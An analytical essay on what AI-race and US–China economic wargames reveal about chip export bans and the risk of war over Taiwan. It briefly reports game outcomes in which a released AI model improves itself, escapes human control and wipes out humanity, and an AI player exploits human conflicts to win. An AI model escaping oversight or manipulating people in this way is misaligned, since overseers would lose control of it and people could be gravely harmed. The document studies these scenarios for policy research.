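The effect on stability is harder to interpret. If the stability score loses four or five points in four turns, it is falling by about a point a turn, so a one-point drop the turn after the US team bans chip sales may have nothing to do with the ban. The facilitators' rulings also affect the score, so a drop after a ban partly reflects their view that bans are destabilising.

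Gruetzemacher and colleagues' example of a disruption is a Chinese blockade of Taiwan's chip exports, not a US export control. A blockade would hurt American companies most, because they buy most of the advanced chips, and China would need warships to enforce it. Kahn puts a worldwide blockade on rung 20 of his 44-rung escalation ladder, and the Defense One ladder ranks a comprehensive blockade level with a large-scale conventional attack. Even a blockade limited to chips is a much graver act than a Commerce Department licensing rule. Stability unsurprisingly fell afterwards, but the fall is little evidence of what a US ban would do.

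In around a third of the most recent games, compute was the leading factor in China's moves against Taiwan, which went as far as seizing TSMC's plants. This is the closest the record comes to showing that a shortage of chips leads to the use of force.

But a China team can want control of Taiwan's chips for two different reasons. It may be short of compute and want the plants for itself, a motive that a US ban would create or strengthen. Or it may want to deprive the Americans of chips, a reason to act even if nobody has restricted its own purchases. Only the first motive supports the idea that a ban is a step toward force, but a figure for how often "compute" was the leading factor includes both.

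Real events also influenced the games. The United States imposed sweeping chip controls in October 2022, about halfway through the period, so anyone who played China after that probably already thought of Taiwan as the source of the chips. A China team could therefore act on a shortage that no US player had caused during the session.

A third of the most recent games is also a small number. Suppose, for illustration, that there were fifteen games, that China moved on Taiwan mainly for compute in five, and that the US team had banned chip sales in twelve, including those five. Even if the ban made no difference, all five would fall among the twelve about one time in four by chance, so the pattern would be weak evidence that the ban was the cause. Testing whether bans have an effect would need many more games and a record of which ones included a ban.

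The Taiwan moves fit a more general pattern. Axios reports that governments in the game that see themselves as falling behind sometimes use military action to stop the leader from "deploying radically transformative AI", and the game's developers say this concern has grown over time. This behavior matches the preventive-attack argument from the previous section, though the players had not necessarily read it. An effective chip ban can give China a motive to attack by making it fall behind, but a US team that sold China chips and then found itself losing would have the same motive.

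A US team might also justify a ban as a way to gain time for AI safety research, but the games give some reason to doubt that players would use the time for that. The developers found that tech firms generally end up racing one another, and that they emphasize safety to governments but often give it low priority internally. If two American companies are racing each other as well as China, slowing China down would still leave them racing each other.

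### The total ban in Paris

TIME's August 2025 article *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* gives the best description of a US chip ban in *Intelligence Rising*. Twelve former government officials, academics and AI researchers played the game in Paris. About an hour in, when the simulated year was 2026, the US team blocked all chip exports to China. The moderator reprimanded the players and told them the ban had raised the odds of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan.

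The ban was fairly clearly a measure of denial, since TIME reports that the US team wanted to stymie Chinese AI development. Nothing suggests that the players chose it instead of a strike, which they had little reason to consider so early in the game. It looks like an opening move, so it is poor evidence that economic pressure substitutes for force.

It is even weaker evidence that economic pressure leads to force, because the moderator made that connection. TIME reports a ruling that an invasion had become more likely, which is an assumption of the exercise, but mentions no invasion or plan by the China team to invade. If the ruling raised the chance of an invasion from 5 percent to 15 percent, for example, 17 out of every 20 sessions with a ban would still have no invasion, and no single session could show whether the moderator's numbers were right.

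A ruling like this can change what players do even if it's wrong. The US team, told that it has provoked a war scare, may send ships or withdraw the ban. The China team learns that the person running the game regards an invasion as a natural response. If its players then invade, an observer can't easily tell whether they were reacting to the loss of chips or to the ruling.

The ruling is defensible, but a moderator could just as reasonably have ruled that the ban raised the odds of rare-earth restrictions or more smuggling. A total ban sets off both mechanisms described in the previous section, because China has less trade to lose by fighting and its leaders expect to grow weaker. But invading would probably not end the shortage, since Taiwan's chip plants would be so hard to keep running. An amphibious invasion also takes months of visible preparation, and Chinese leaders have reasons to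 take Taiwan or leave it alone that have nothing to do with AI. China would risk much less by restricting rare-earth exports.

The ban didn't stop the race. Successful research soon put human-level AI within reach by 2027, and in that turn none of the teams spent anything on safety. The moderator told them that an AI-enabled catastrophe was now only a matter of time, unless all-out war came first. In 2027 one team released a powerful model without being sure it was safe. The model improved itself, escaped human control and eventually wiped out humanity with nanotechnology.

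The Paris game ended in a loss of control, while the feared war over Taiwan remained only a possibility. That outcome can't be attributed to the ban, which was one decision in a session where everyone distrusted everyone else. But it raises the possibility that a ban can make the race more reckless without starting a war, an effect that looking only for signs of war would miss. In the model by Abraham and colleagues, a country tempted to accelerate does so at the expense of safety. TIME does not identify the team that released the AI model in Paris. If it was the China team, the ban may have contributed to its haste, and if it was the US team, cutting off its rival hadn't made it feel secure enough to wait.

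The ban came in 2026 and the game ended in 2027, far too soon for a chip shortage to build up, so the ban had very little chance to work as a substitute for anything. The effect of an economic move therefore depends heavily on the pace of research in the game. If human-level AI had been fifteen years away, the same ban could have mattered a great deal.

That pace reflects the designers' beliefs. According to TIME, the staff of the nonprofit behind the game think that extremely powerful AI will arrive within a few years and is very likely to be dangerous, and they built this view into the rules. The creators admit that the game is a flawed tool for predicting the future. Ross Gruetzemacher, who moderated the Paris session and is the lead author of the study of the 43 games, said he hoped players would leave with "a more visceral sense of how fast things can go catastrophically wrong". A moderator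 with that aim has good reason to give reckless moves immediate, frightening consequences, which is sensible teaching but makes those consequences hard to use as evidence.

### Who plays China

Most of the people who have played China in *Intelligence Rising* are British or American. They draw on what they have read about Beijing, much of it written in English by people worried about Taiwan.

Having Westerners play China could skew the results in either direction. Western players may overrate how much chips drive Chinese policy on Taiwan, since chips are why people in AI policy talk about the island. A game about AI also encourages the China team to see Taiwan as a supply of compute, while actual Chinese leaders would also be thinking about sovereignty, the army's readiness and their own position in the party. But Western players may also be too cautious, since they are less likely to feel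 that losing access to chips is a national humiliation.

Sometimes one person plays China alone. In one five-player game, two of the others shared the United States and the other two played Tencent and Alphabet. The China player had played before and began making secret moves backed by large amounts of resources while the others were still learning the rules. In a group like that, Chinese policy can depend on how well one person knows the rules. Secrecy also means that a US team may respond to a rival without seeing its most important projects.

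The other difficulty is that much of the evidence rests on the memories of three facilitators who also helped design the game. A pattern that all three remember could reflect what players did or how the facilitators have come to rule on it, and this method makes the two very hard to distinguish. The claim about Taiwan is somewhat more reliable than the claim about stability, because sending forces to seize a chip plant is a choice by players that a facilitator would remember. The players' reasons for doing it are more open to reinterpretation.

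US officials have run similar exercises with better-informed players. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, told TIME that in 2022 he started a planning process to prepare for the possible arrival of AGI. Officials met in the White House Situation Room and tried to anticipate how the United States and China would act under different circumstances, "playing them against each other." The Commerce Department, which writes and administers the chip controls, took part, along with the departments of Defense, State and Energy. The details are classified and Sullivan would not disclose how the exercises ended, so outsiders can't know whether any participants thought a chip ban would make war more likely. The first sweeping chip controls came out the same year, but the timing alone doesn't show that they were connected to the exercises.

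### The AI Futures Project's exercises

The AI Futures Project is a nonprofit led by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and is best known for *AI 2027*, a detailed story of how a race to superhuman AI might go. It also runs tabletop exercises in which players represent the US and Chinese governments, the leading AI labs, Europe and the AI safety community. One player represents the AI systems and draws their goals at random from a set that includes harmless ones, dangerous ones and mixtures.

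A participant in two of these exercises reported that the humans easily won one and the AIs easily won the other. The first followed a scenario similar to the project's "Plan A", in which the US president is more worried about AI and more competent than the designers expect. The United States led an international agreement to pause AI for as long as possible. In the second, "Optimal China", the Chinese government was the worried and competent one, and it regarded both extinction and American dominance as unacceptable. Everyone else behaved as the players thought they would in reality.

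The participant's explanation is that China has much less leverage than the United States to push for a pause, because the Americans have more compute and more influence abroad. In the Plan A exercise, China couldn't even persuade economic partners such as Brazil to back its counterproposal, because they were afraid to oppose the United States. It is unclear whether Brazil feared sanctions or something else, but Washington seems to have benefited from that fear, perhaps without needing to make a threat. In Optimal China, Beijing was still in a difficult position even though it put all its resources into closing the compute gap and could be ahead on safety.

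A small calculation with invented numbers shows why the gap in compute mattered so much. Suppose the benefits of advanced AI are worth 1 in total. If the two governments race, the United States wins with some probability, and there is a risk that the AI takes over and leaves the winner with nothing. If they agree to pause, that risk disappears and they share the benefits. Each government will accept any share at least as large as what it expects from racing.

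| US chance of winning the race | Risk of AI takeover | Least that China would accept | Most that the US would give |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 20% | 0.24 | 0.44 |
| 100% | 20% | 0 | 0.20 |
| 70% | none | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 100% | none | 0 | 0 |

China will accept any share when the United States is certain to win, which the participant said was the case in the Plan A exercise. But China will get an offer only if the Americans fear a takeover. Optimal China resembles the last row because the American government and the leading lab don't care about that danger, so Beijing can offer them nothing they want.

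In this calculation, the size of the range of possible deals (the difference between the last two columns) always equals the risk of takeover. Chip controls that raise the American chance of winning from 70 to 100 percent shift the whole range in Washington's favour without shrinking it. China ends up with less, which gives it a reason to bargain before the controls take hold, or to do something more drastic.

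The controls can still prevent a deal if the two governments disagree about how well the controls work. Suppose the risk of takeover is 20 percent, Washington believes its controls have made victory certain, and Beijing thinks it still has a 30 percent chance of winning. Washington will then give up no more than 0.20 and Beijing will accept no less than 0.24, so they reach no deal, although both would gain from one. Chinese smuggling and stockpiling make this disagreement more likely, because Beijing knows much better than Washington how many chips China has.

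Economic pressure is also one of the few things China could use against an American government that isn't afraid of AI. If restrictions on rare earths left the United States 0.10 worse off for as long as there was no agreement, it would be willing to give up 0.10 more in every row, including the last. The restrictions would hurt China too, and they would need to work quickly, because the exercises start only about nine months before superintelligence. That rules out a good deal of economic pressure but probably not this kind, as buyers hold limited stocks of magnets. The more serious doubt is whether the restrictions would hurt the right people, since a shortage of magnets stops car factories and arms production long before it stops an AI lab with a full data centre. A president who expects to win everything within the year might put up with the shortage.

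The participant mentions no rare-earth restriction or new chip ban in either exercise. China is already behind in compute when play begins, so a US player benefits from years of export controls without having to impose any, and never sees how China responded as it fell behind. That is probably the main reason economic moves seem less important here than in *Intelligence Rising*.

Kokotajlo agrees that the China team's situation was rough, but thinks it could have been bolder and might do better another time by pressing for a deal early. The finding that China has little leverage comes from one run of the scenario, in which the China team by his account held back, so it is only a reasonable guess about a late stage of the race.

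At one point in the Optimal China exercise, conventional missiles destroyed data centres that held much of the world's compute. The participant doesn't say who fired them or what led to the attack, so it's unknown whether economic pressure had failed first. Taiwan then became even more important, because each month of its chip production now made up a larger share of the world's remaining compute.

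Suppose Taiwan produces enough chips each month to add 5 percent to the world's installed compute. If missiles destroy three-quarters of what is installed, a month of Taiwan's output adds 20 percent to the rest, so cutting off a rival's access to those chips has four times the effect. Here force came first and made economic pressure far more powerful, whereas discussions of escalation mostly assume that governments try economic pressure first and use force when it fails. A government that has just bombed a data centre would want a chip ban to keep its rival from rebuilding. A ban that would otherwise take years to have much effect might matter within months, and Taiwan would become more valuable to both sides. This arithmetic lends some support to one reader of the participant's account, who objected that a Chinese seizure of Taiwan seems rather likely unless AI progress is extremely fast,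 and that these exercises don't take it seriously enough.

Unlike *Intelligence Rising*, the exercises also have a player who acts for the AIs. In the participant's experience, the AIs exploit any conflict between humans to advance their own goals. A dispute over chips would presumably serve them as well as a military one, so a chip ban could do harm even if China never retaliated. But this depends on how persuasive and devious the designers allow the AIs to be, and the participant wasn't sure real AIs would be as persuasive.

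Like *Intelligence Rising*, these exercises can't show what a chip ban does. The two exercises the participant compared differed in which government was cautious, and no two runs differed only in whether the US team had cut off China's chips. Testing the ban's effect would require playing the same scenario many times and changing only the ban, which is a lot to ask of a dozen people who have each given up half a day. A two-player game, such as RAND's *Breakwater* from April 2026, is much easier to repeat. But with one player per side, there are no colleagues to argue with about whether to choose the ban or the strike, and that argument is central to RAND's cabinet-style exercises.

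## Simulated cabinet meetings about a Chinese AGI programme

In RAND's Day After AGI exercises, players act as a Principals Committee, the cabinet-level group of the National Security Council that meets without the president and then advises him. In real life, senior advisers usually argue about cutting off another country's chips before a US president does it. The Commerce Department would have to write the rule, the Treasury would ask how markets will react, and the Defense Department might object that a ban works too slowly. One RAND scenario, Two Moonshots, opens with news that China is trying to build AGI within a year.

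### How the meeting works

The "Day After" method predates concern about AGI. RAND used it to study nuclear proliferation and then information warfare, as its *Strategic Information Warfare* recounts. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes the AGI version in reporting on Robot Insurgency, a sister scenario in which rogue AI agents carry out a huge cyberattack. Ten to sixteen people take part in a two-hour session that needs no preparation, and a facilitator chairs as the National Security Advisor. After an expert briefs them on the crisis, participants ask questions, discuss courses of action prepared by their imaginary staffs, and make a recommendation to the president.

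In a second turn the situation changes, usually for the worse, and the committee advises again. At the end the facilitator asks the players what they now think of their first recommendation. The scenario is set 12 to 18 months in the future, and players assume the world is otherwise much as it is today. The setting includes the US chip controls on China in force since 2022, so a player who proposes a "chip ban" is proposing to tighten them.

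Smith and colleagues describe no limit on how many actions the committee may recommend, so a player, unlike a team in *Intelligence Rising*, can support a ban without giving up anything else. Both of the scenario's turns are written in advance, and the second brings the same news whatever the committee recommends in the first, so a ban doesn't slow China or anger it.

Notetakers record the discussion, and RAND analysts search the notes for the judgements that advice depended on, the capabilities players wished the government had, and the plans they thought it should write. Girven, a member of the RAND team, says the aim is to prepare for crises, not predict them. He counted 52 sessions across nine scenarios, including one called Cyber Surprise, and more than 1,400 hours of play, with about thirteen players a session. RAND has since run hundreds of simulations, according to its *"Day After"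 AGI Games*.

The players know more about Washington than those in most AI-race games, but fewer of them have held high office than the cabinet setting suggests. In the four Robot Insurgency sessions, 7 of the 50 players were current or former senior principals, 10 were current or former government staff, and 33 were analysts from RAND or elsewhere. One session had one government staffer and eleven analysts. The mix in Two Moonshots may have differed.

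RAND also recruited participants partly for their interest in AI, so they were probably more willing than a real cabinet to take AGI seriously. Dean Ball, who worked on the Trump administration's AI policy until August 2025, told TIME that most people in the administration thought talk of AI rapidly improving itself was "overblown and unlikely to happen". Officials with that view might have spent the two-hour meeting questioning whether the scenario was realistic.

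### Two Moonshots

*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), the first report in the series, covers six runs of the scenario. In the first turn, US intelligence agencies report that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on a "moonshot" programme to reach AGI within 12 months. In the second, a leading American AI company says it has crossed a performance threshold that amounts to AGI and asks the US government for direct support.

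The players first had to judge how close AGI was. China's twelve-month target implied that it was close. The American company made a similar claim, but it was asking for help and so had a reason to exaggerate. The sum of money doesn't settle the question either. TIME reported in August 2025 that five US companies were together putting hundreds of billions of dollars into data centres, and none of them had announced AGI.

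Advisers could also draw opposite conclusions about export controls from the scenario, in which China is aiming for AGI within a year despite US chip controls in place since 2022. One adviser could conclude that the controls have failed and that Washington needs something stronger. Another could conclude that the controls are why the programme will probably miss its deadline, and that Washington should close the gaps in them.

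The most prominent economic measures in Predd and colleagues' key takeaways are domestic. When asked what was holding American AI companies back, participants often recommended capital investment and looser energy regulation, and some wanted to give the companies access to proprietary or even classified data. The takeaways are much less specific about measures aimed at Beijing. They refer to "actions to counter China's AI progress", which could cover a licensing rule, a cyberattack on a training run or a strike on a data centre.

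It is hard to say whether economic pressure replaced force. Participants recognised that some options might help American AI development but make relations between the two countries less stable. If they counted tighter chip controls among those options, they saw economic pressure as dangerous in itself. If they meant only sabotage and military threats, tighter controls may have been the cautious alternative. Notes on who proposed each measure, and what they feared would follow, could show which options they meant.

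Although speeding up AI development at home takes nothing from China, it can give China much the same motive for a preventive attack as a ban does, because China falls behind either way. Domestic investment is probably less provocative, since it leaves trade between the two countries alone and humiliates nobody, but the exercise can't measure by how much.

### What a ban could do in twelve months

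A chip ban normally takes years to have much effect, but it can slow a crash programme somewhat sooner because the programme relies on chips it hasn't bought yet. In an invented example, Chinese data centres initially supply 100 units of compute a month, and the programme needs 2,000 units in total. Without a ban, new chips add 20 units of monthly capacity each month. After a ban, smuggling and domestic production add only 5.

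| US action | Month in which China's programme finishes |
|---|---|
| No ban | 11th |
| Ban takes effect at once | 15th |
| Ban takes effect after three months | 13th |
| Ban takes effect after three months, and China doubles its buying until then | 10th |

The immediate ban delays the programme by four months but doesn't stop it. Three months of warning halves the delay. If China uses the warning to stockpile, the programme finishes earlier than it would with no ban. The last row is somewhat unfair, since a government with $200 billion and a one-year deadline would presumably already be buying chips as fast as it could. Still, the warning matters, because Chinese firms did buy heavily before the Dutch and Japanese equipment controls took effect.

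Predd and colleagues report that participants in the exercise who thought AGI would give the first country to reach it a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, and that carrying it out would mean bypassing the government's usual processes. For export controls, those processes include drafting the rule, consulting industry and persuading allies. Skipping them gives China less time to stockpile, but it also removes a stage at which someone might notice a flaw. On one account, officials carrying out the US freeze of Japanese assets in 1941 made it much harsher than the president intended, and haste would make that sort of mistake more likely.

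Whether four months is worth having depends on the second turn. If an American company has just reached AGI and a short lead decides everything, extending that lead from about eleven months to fifteen could be very valuable. If China would catch up a year later without lasting harm, the ban achieves little and could seriously damage relations. The example doesn't show which is right, because it leaves out what AGI does once someone has it.

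### First-mover advantage and safety

The clearest finding from the six runs is that players' advice followed their beliefs about AGI. The more strongly players believed in a first-mover advantage, meaning that the country that reaches AGI second never catches up, the more seriously they took options that might help the United States win but could destabilise relations with China. Players who thought falling behind China was a greater danger than AI's threat to humanity favoured countering China's progress or accelerating America's. Those more worried about safety would accept a smaller lead over China in exchange for an entente, an understanding between the two governments aimed at keeping people safe in the longer term.

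The evidence for this pattern is limited. Six sessions of ten to sixteen people would make between 60 and 96 players, and those in each session argued together, so their opinions weren't independent. It is also unclear whether the belief or the policy view came first. Someone who already favours a hard line on China may find the idea of a decisive first-mover advantage convincing because it supports that line. RAND could test this with a small change to the staff paper, telling half the groups that a lead in AGI would last and the other half that it would fade within a year. Any difference in their advice about chips would be better evidence that the belief matters.

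In Robot Insurgency, players made a similar distinction between confronting China and working with it, and thought it would be very hard to do both. If China had launched the cyberattack, they said, it was an act of war, and the United States should respond assertively enough to preempt Chinese action elsewhere, for example in the Taiwan Strait. If a rogue AI had launched it, they wanted rapid cooperation with Beijing to lock down networks.

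The attack in that scenario had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, which helps to explain why the discussion turned to mobilisation. A government would find it hard to justify missile strikes in response to even an alarming research programme, because the programme itself kills nobody. Advisers in Two Moonshots are therefore likely to prefer economic measures, so a preference for tighter controls there wouldn't show that they would choose them after an attack.

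Tighter controls may not avoid the choice between confrontation and cooperation, even though Washington can restrict chips and negotiate at the same time. A safety-minded adviser could object that Beijing might take an offer of an entente made a week after a new chip ban as an attempt to lock in American superiority. The same adviser might see existing controls as something to trade away, since easing them is one obvious way to give up some advantage over China. How a player who wants an entente votes on chips therefore depends on whether the player sees controls as an insult to Beijing or as a bargaining asset.

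Jake Sullivan doesn't fit either camp. He told TIME that it was "a distinct possibility" that the darker view of AI risk was right, and that this called for very assertive policies to manage the risk. He also said he saw no contradiction between AI safety and a vigorous effort to win the race, because winning is worth little if AI then works against its builders. He served in the Biden administration, which imposed the 2022 chip controls. Concern about safety doesn't always lead to accommodation with China, even if it tended to among RAND's players.

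Besides the four departments already mentioned, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence sent representatives to the classified scenario process that Sullivan started in 2022. The intelligence office could have given participants a better-informed picture of Beijing than most games have, but Sullivan hasn't said who represented China or whether the officials compared chip controls with other options.

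### Advice without an answer from Beijing

An adviser deciding whether to back a ban has to weigh its possible benefits against the Chinese response it might provoke. In another invented example, the ban has a 10 percent chance of turning a Chinese victory in the race into an American one, and a damaging Chinese response would do the United States 1 unit of harm. The ban is worth backing if a tenth of the value of finishing first, in the same units, is greater than the probability of that response.

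For an adviser who values finishing first at 10, the ban makes sense unless Beijing is certain to retaliate. For one who values it at 3, the ban makes sense only if the chance of retaliation is below 30 percent, and for one who values it at 1, only if the chance is below 10 percent. Two Moonshots gives players plenty of opportunity to argue about the value of finishing first but no new information about the chance of retaliation. This hardly matters for the first adviser, but the second adviser's recommendation depends entirely on that chance. If nobody raises the subject, the second adviser is in effect assuming that the chance is zero, which makes the ban look safe.

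Real principals also meet without a Chinese representative and have to guess how Beijing will respond. The exercise is therefore a realistic simulation of a meeting, and the preferences it records may well resemble those of actual advisers, but it can't show whether the players' advice was good. The lack of an opponent can make players too cautious as well as too bold. Some may treat an invasion of Taiwan as the likely response to any new ban, when Beijing might only have delayed some export licences.

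The timing of Two Moonshots makes the gap more serious. China has the most reason to act drastically just after the second turn, when it learns that an American company claims to have AGI and wants government backing. If the committee has also tightened chip controls in the first turn, Beijing would see its rival pulling ahead while its own supply of compute shrinks. In *Intelligence Rising*, governments that saw themselves falling behind sometimes turned to military action at a point like this. In RAND's exercise, the players are by then reviewing their first recommendation. They know that an American company may have won, which could make an earlier ban look like an unnecessary step or a sensible precaution, but they cannot find out how China responded to it.

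Other exercises have included a player for Beijing. Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025) describes a crisis simulation that the policy group ran alongside a Johns Hopkins symposium in Washington on 8 April 2025. The crisis began with ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at an AI lab, followed by signs of foreign interference and then the possibility that China had discovered AGI. Participants represented US bodies such as the CIA and the State Department, and foreign governments including China's. They struggled with how to verify the intelligence and what response would be proportionate, and one attendee, Peter Huang, said there was "no plan, no manual" for any of it.

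The institute's account omits what the China players did and whether anyone proposed sanctions or export controls. It does show that a short workshop can include someone playing Beijing. But the scenario combined a runaway AI, foreign meddling and a Chinese breakthrough, so even a full transcript might not show which of these the players were responding to. Two Moonshots is a much clearer test of how advisers react to a Chinese programme. Adding a third turn, in which a few China specialists decide how Beijing responds, would be enough to test the advice as well.

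In CSIS's *Red Kraken* cyber exercise, an AI agent played China and attacked the commercial logistics that the US military depends on. While the US side tried to defend a broad range of targets, the agent switched to undefended software that forecasts demand and schedules cargo, and began to corrupt the information people used to make decisions. An AI agent is a doubtful stand-in for the Chinese leadership, and the exercise was not about a dispute over AGI. But a committee that has considered only how China might replace its lost chips could be similarly surprised if Beijing restricted something that nobody had thought to stockpile.

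Two Moonshots also leaves out allies, though the method could include them. Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026), in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, used it with groups of fifteen to twenty senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France, who played members of their own cabinets. Those sessions dealt with AI-enabled threats rather than a Chinese AGI programme. A Dutch cabinet asked by the United States to stop servicing ASML's machines in China would have to weigh a large loss of business against a danger it might not believe in. If it refused or took three months to agree, the ban would be weaker than the one the American committee had recommended.

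## Economic-conflict wargames between the United States and China

RAND's cabinet players could recommend tighter chip controls, but they never learned how Beijing would respond. In economic-conflict wargames, a China team or the people running the game respond to each move. These games cover trade, industrial subsidies or Taiwan rather than a race to build AGI. A China team that loses access to American technology loses growth and market share, which it can hope to win back later, so its responses are an imperfect guide to an AI crisis. But they show how a target behaves under sustained pressure, which most AI games leave out.

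### Three years of economic conflict over Taiwan

The most detailed game in which people played the target country took place at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in June 2023. Thirty experts played nearly a dozen countries over two days, according to the MIT Wargaming Lab's *Flagship Games*. Gilboy and Heginbotham, who helped run the game, describe it in *America Needs a Single Integrated Operational Plan for Economic Conflict With China* (2023).

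The game starts in 2025 and has three turns, each covering a year. A control team rules on the results after each turn. Taiwan has elected a president who stresses Taiwan's separate identity, and Beijing has begun military exercises near the island's ports and imposed customs rules that disrupt its trade. The US president has told his advisers to prepare economic responses and avoid military conflict, so the US team's opening moves are not evidence that players prefer sanctions to force. The later turns are more informative, because by then economic measures had failed to make Beijing give way.

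In the 2025 turn, the US team revised its tariffs to hit China's high-tech sectors and expanded financial sanctions. The China team responded by limiting exports of industrial inputs and some commodities, including chemicals that drug makers need. It applied the limits to US allies too, although they had not joined the sanctions and had only refused to recognise the customs rules. The China team also sold US financial assets. Gilboy and Heginbotham think the sale may have been defensive, but it added to the impression that China was on the attack.

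The dispute spread across industries in 2026. The US team froze some Chinese bank assets, restricted exports of high-tech components and services, and organised its allies to stop new direct investment in China. The China team increased public spending at home and worked with India and Russia to get round the sanctions. It then offered Europe better trade terms while hinting that it might otherwise support Russia's war in Ukraine. The Europeans paid far more attention to the threat than to the offer, and increased their support for Taiwan. Japan banned exports of high-tech equipment to China and had its coast guard escort Japanese ships sailing to Taiwan.

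In 2027, the China team offered to de-escalate if Taipei handed over detailed customs data, which would mean giving up a symbolic part of its sovereignty. The team was also considering much harsher export limits that would have shut down a large part of China's own economy. One participant called these limits a "murder-suicide package". The United States and its allies backed military escorts for shipments to Taiwan if the Chinese measures continued. The game ended before it was clear whether Taipei would concede or the conflict would become military.

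In MIT's economic model, the crisis made the world economy about 4 percent, or $4.3 trillion, smaller in 2027 than it would otherwise have been. The loss was 4 percent for the United States, 11 percent for China and 32 percent for Taiwan, which the coalition was trying to protect.

Nobody opened fire. The escorts came closest to force, and they were a response to Chinese interference with Taiwan's shipping, which began before any US sanctions. The coalition would have had to decide about escorts even without US sanctions. Economic pressure seems to have run alongside preparations for force without causing them.

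The China team's behaviour doesn't fit the step reading well. After the first year, it found few new ways to hurt the United States that wouldn't hurt China as much or more. In Copeland's theory, a government in that position is dangerous because it can see its prospects getting worse. The China team instead proposed a settlement. However, the terms were easy for it to offer because the burden would have fallen on Taiwan. The game also ended before anyone learned what Beijing would do if Taipei refused.

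Gilboy and Heginbotham conclude that sanctions can help deter an attack, especially an economic one, but don't replace military action. They argue that gradual escalation weakens deterrence and that heavy sanctions work best early and all at once. They want Washington to plan such sanctions in advance, as it once planned nuclear strikes, and to warn Beijing of what it would face.

One run of one game can't establish that a single heavy blow early on would have worked better, since the US team increased pressure gradually and nobody played the alternative. There is also reason to doubt it. In MIT's game, the China team ran short of economic responses after a year. A heavy early blow might bring it to that point within weeks, with its military options untouched, and McCormack and Pascoe's argument about severe sanctions suggests that an attack then becomes more likely. An early blow also leaves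 the US team with less to threaten later.

Governments may be unwilling to impose severe sanctions early. CNAS's *No Winners in This Game* (2023) draws on a sanctions game set in the run-up to a potential conflict over Taiwan. Its main insight was that limited sanctions are less likely to change Chinese policy, but the United States and its partners may hesitate to impose severe ones because of the risk to their own economies. CNAS adds that the political will for sanctions has historically appeared only when a crisis arrives, and that the harshest measures would probably come after fighting had started. Those measures would come too late to replace or provoke a war.

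### How much room players had for force

Most of these games restrict military action in some way, so the absence of fighting often reflects the rules. CSIS's *Beyond the Brink* (2019) covers two one-day simulations of a US–China trade war, held that March and May, with six American experts on each side. The organisers ruled out military options because they wanted to study economic escalation, so neither game could test whether a trade war would lead to fighting.

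RAND also ruled out war in an exercise it ran in 2022, but some players tried to go to war anyway. *Supply Chain Interdependence and Geopolitical Vulnerability* (Martin, Baldwin and colleagues, 2023) describes how US officials, congressional staff and industry representatives had to respond to a Chinese "quarantine" of Taiwan, set in 2025. In the scenario, Chinese forces inspect all cargo and Beijing forbids the island to sell advanced chips to the United States. China's moves were scripted rather than chosen by players.

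In one version of RAND's scenario, Taiwan agrees to unification and China takes over its chip plants. In the other, Taiwan refuses but stops selling advanced chips to any country, hoping to placate Beijing. Beijing then cuts off almost all of the island's fuel imports, and all its chip production stops. That removes 41 percent of the world's capacity for high-end logic chips (those with features smaller than 22 nanometres) and 35 percent of the capacity for simpler ones. The players could abandon Taiwan's autonomy or accept years of economic depression while the United States and its allies built new plants, which would take two to five years on optimistic assumptions.

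According to Martin and colleagues, some players immediately looked for military responses, even in the version where Taiwan gave in without a fight. This is some of the better evidence for the step reading in any of these games. The Americans in the exercise were in roughly the position that a US chip ban would put China in, because a foreign power had cut off their advanced chips and they had no quick replacement. For the version where Taiwan gave in, RAND's suggested responses for players include immigration reform, sanctions and limits on sharing technology, but not force. Its account of the other version does mention breaking the quarantine by force, even though the exercise excluded an armed response.

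The comparison has limits. Chinese forces were already surrounding Taiwan, so the players were reacting to a military act as well as an economic one. Martin and colleagues don't say how many players wanted a military response. Stockpiling was no use to the Americans because most advanced chips are made for one particular product. AI chips are more interchangeable, so a Chinese government that expected a ban could do more to prepare by stockpiling them.

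CNAS left players more freedom in a trade game it ran on 17 March 2025, two weeks before President Trump announced tariffs on most of the world. Kilcrease and Gertz (2025) report in *Game Over?* that teams representing the United States, China, Europe, North America and the rest of the world played three turns covering April 2025 to October 2026. The scenario imposed most of the US tariffs, and players could take both economic and noneconomic actions. China also seized a Taiwanese warship in the scenario, and some teams were willing to coordinate sanctions in response.

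In April 2023, CNAS ran a game for the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party about defeating an invasion of Taiwan, in which players could use diplomatic and economic tools as well as military ones. Five months later, the committee took part in the Silverado exercise, which was about deterring an invasion while Chinese forces were still massing. Together, the exercises cover economic pressure before and during an invasion, but neither tests whether that pressure provokes one.

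| Game | First economic move | Target's answer | Did force follow? | Who decided the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSIS, March 2019 | US import bans on 15 Chinese car and parts makers (organisers' choice) | Complaint to the World Trade Organization; trade talks with other countries | Rules excluded it | Players, who reached no deal |
| CSIS, May 2019 | Japanese ban on Chinese investment in critical technologies (organisers' choice) | Boycotts and inspections of Japanese goods | Rules excluded it | Players, who reached no deal; organisers spoke for other countries |
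| RAND, 2022 | Chinese ban on Taiwan's sales of advanced chips to the US (script) | Calls for more analysis, stockpiling and rationing | Rules excluded it, but some players looked for military responses | Facilitators |
| MIT, 2023 | US tariffs and financial sanctions | Limits on exports of industrial inputs; sale of US assets | No fighting; coalition backed military escorts | Players, with a control team ruling on effects; open ending |
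| Silverado, 2023 | None played; participants discussed US leverage | Participants' own predictions | Scenario began with Chinese forces massing | Nobody; the exercise was a discussion |
| CNAS, 2025 | US tariffs, mostly from the scenario | Most targets bargained and kept retaliation in reserve | None reported after the tariffs | Players, though organisers acting as President Trump could overrule the US team |

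No player in the games in the table responded to an economic move with an attack, but only the MIT and CNAS games gave players much chance to do so. Where the rules allowed freer play, targets mostly responded with a few recognisable kinds of economic measures.

### Replies in kind

The simplest response to economic coercion is to retaliate in kind. In CSIS's May simulation, Japan answered Chinese boycotts by blocking Chinese fruit and vegetables. Later the US team blocked imports from 48 Chinese technology companies, filed thirty complaints about stolen intellectual property and sanctioned the heads of three manufacturers with military ties. The China team held products from 47 American companies for administrative review, nearly matching the US number. It also held up American farm goods at ports and stopped censoring anti-American posts. It avoided new laws because it feared they would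 scare off investors from other countries.

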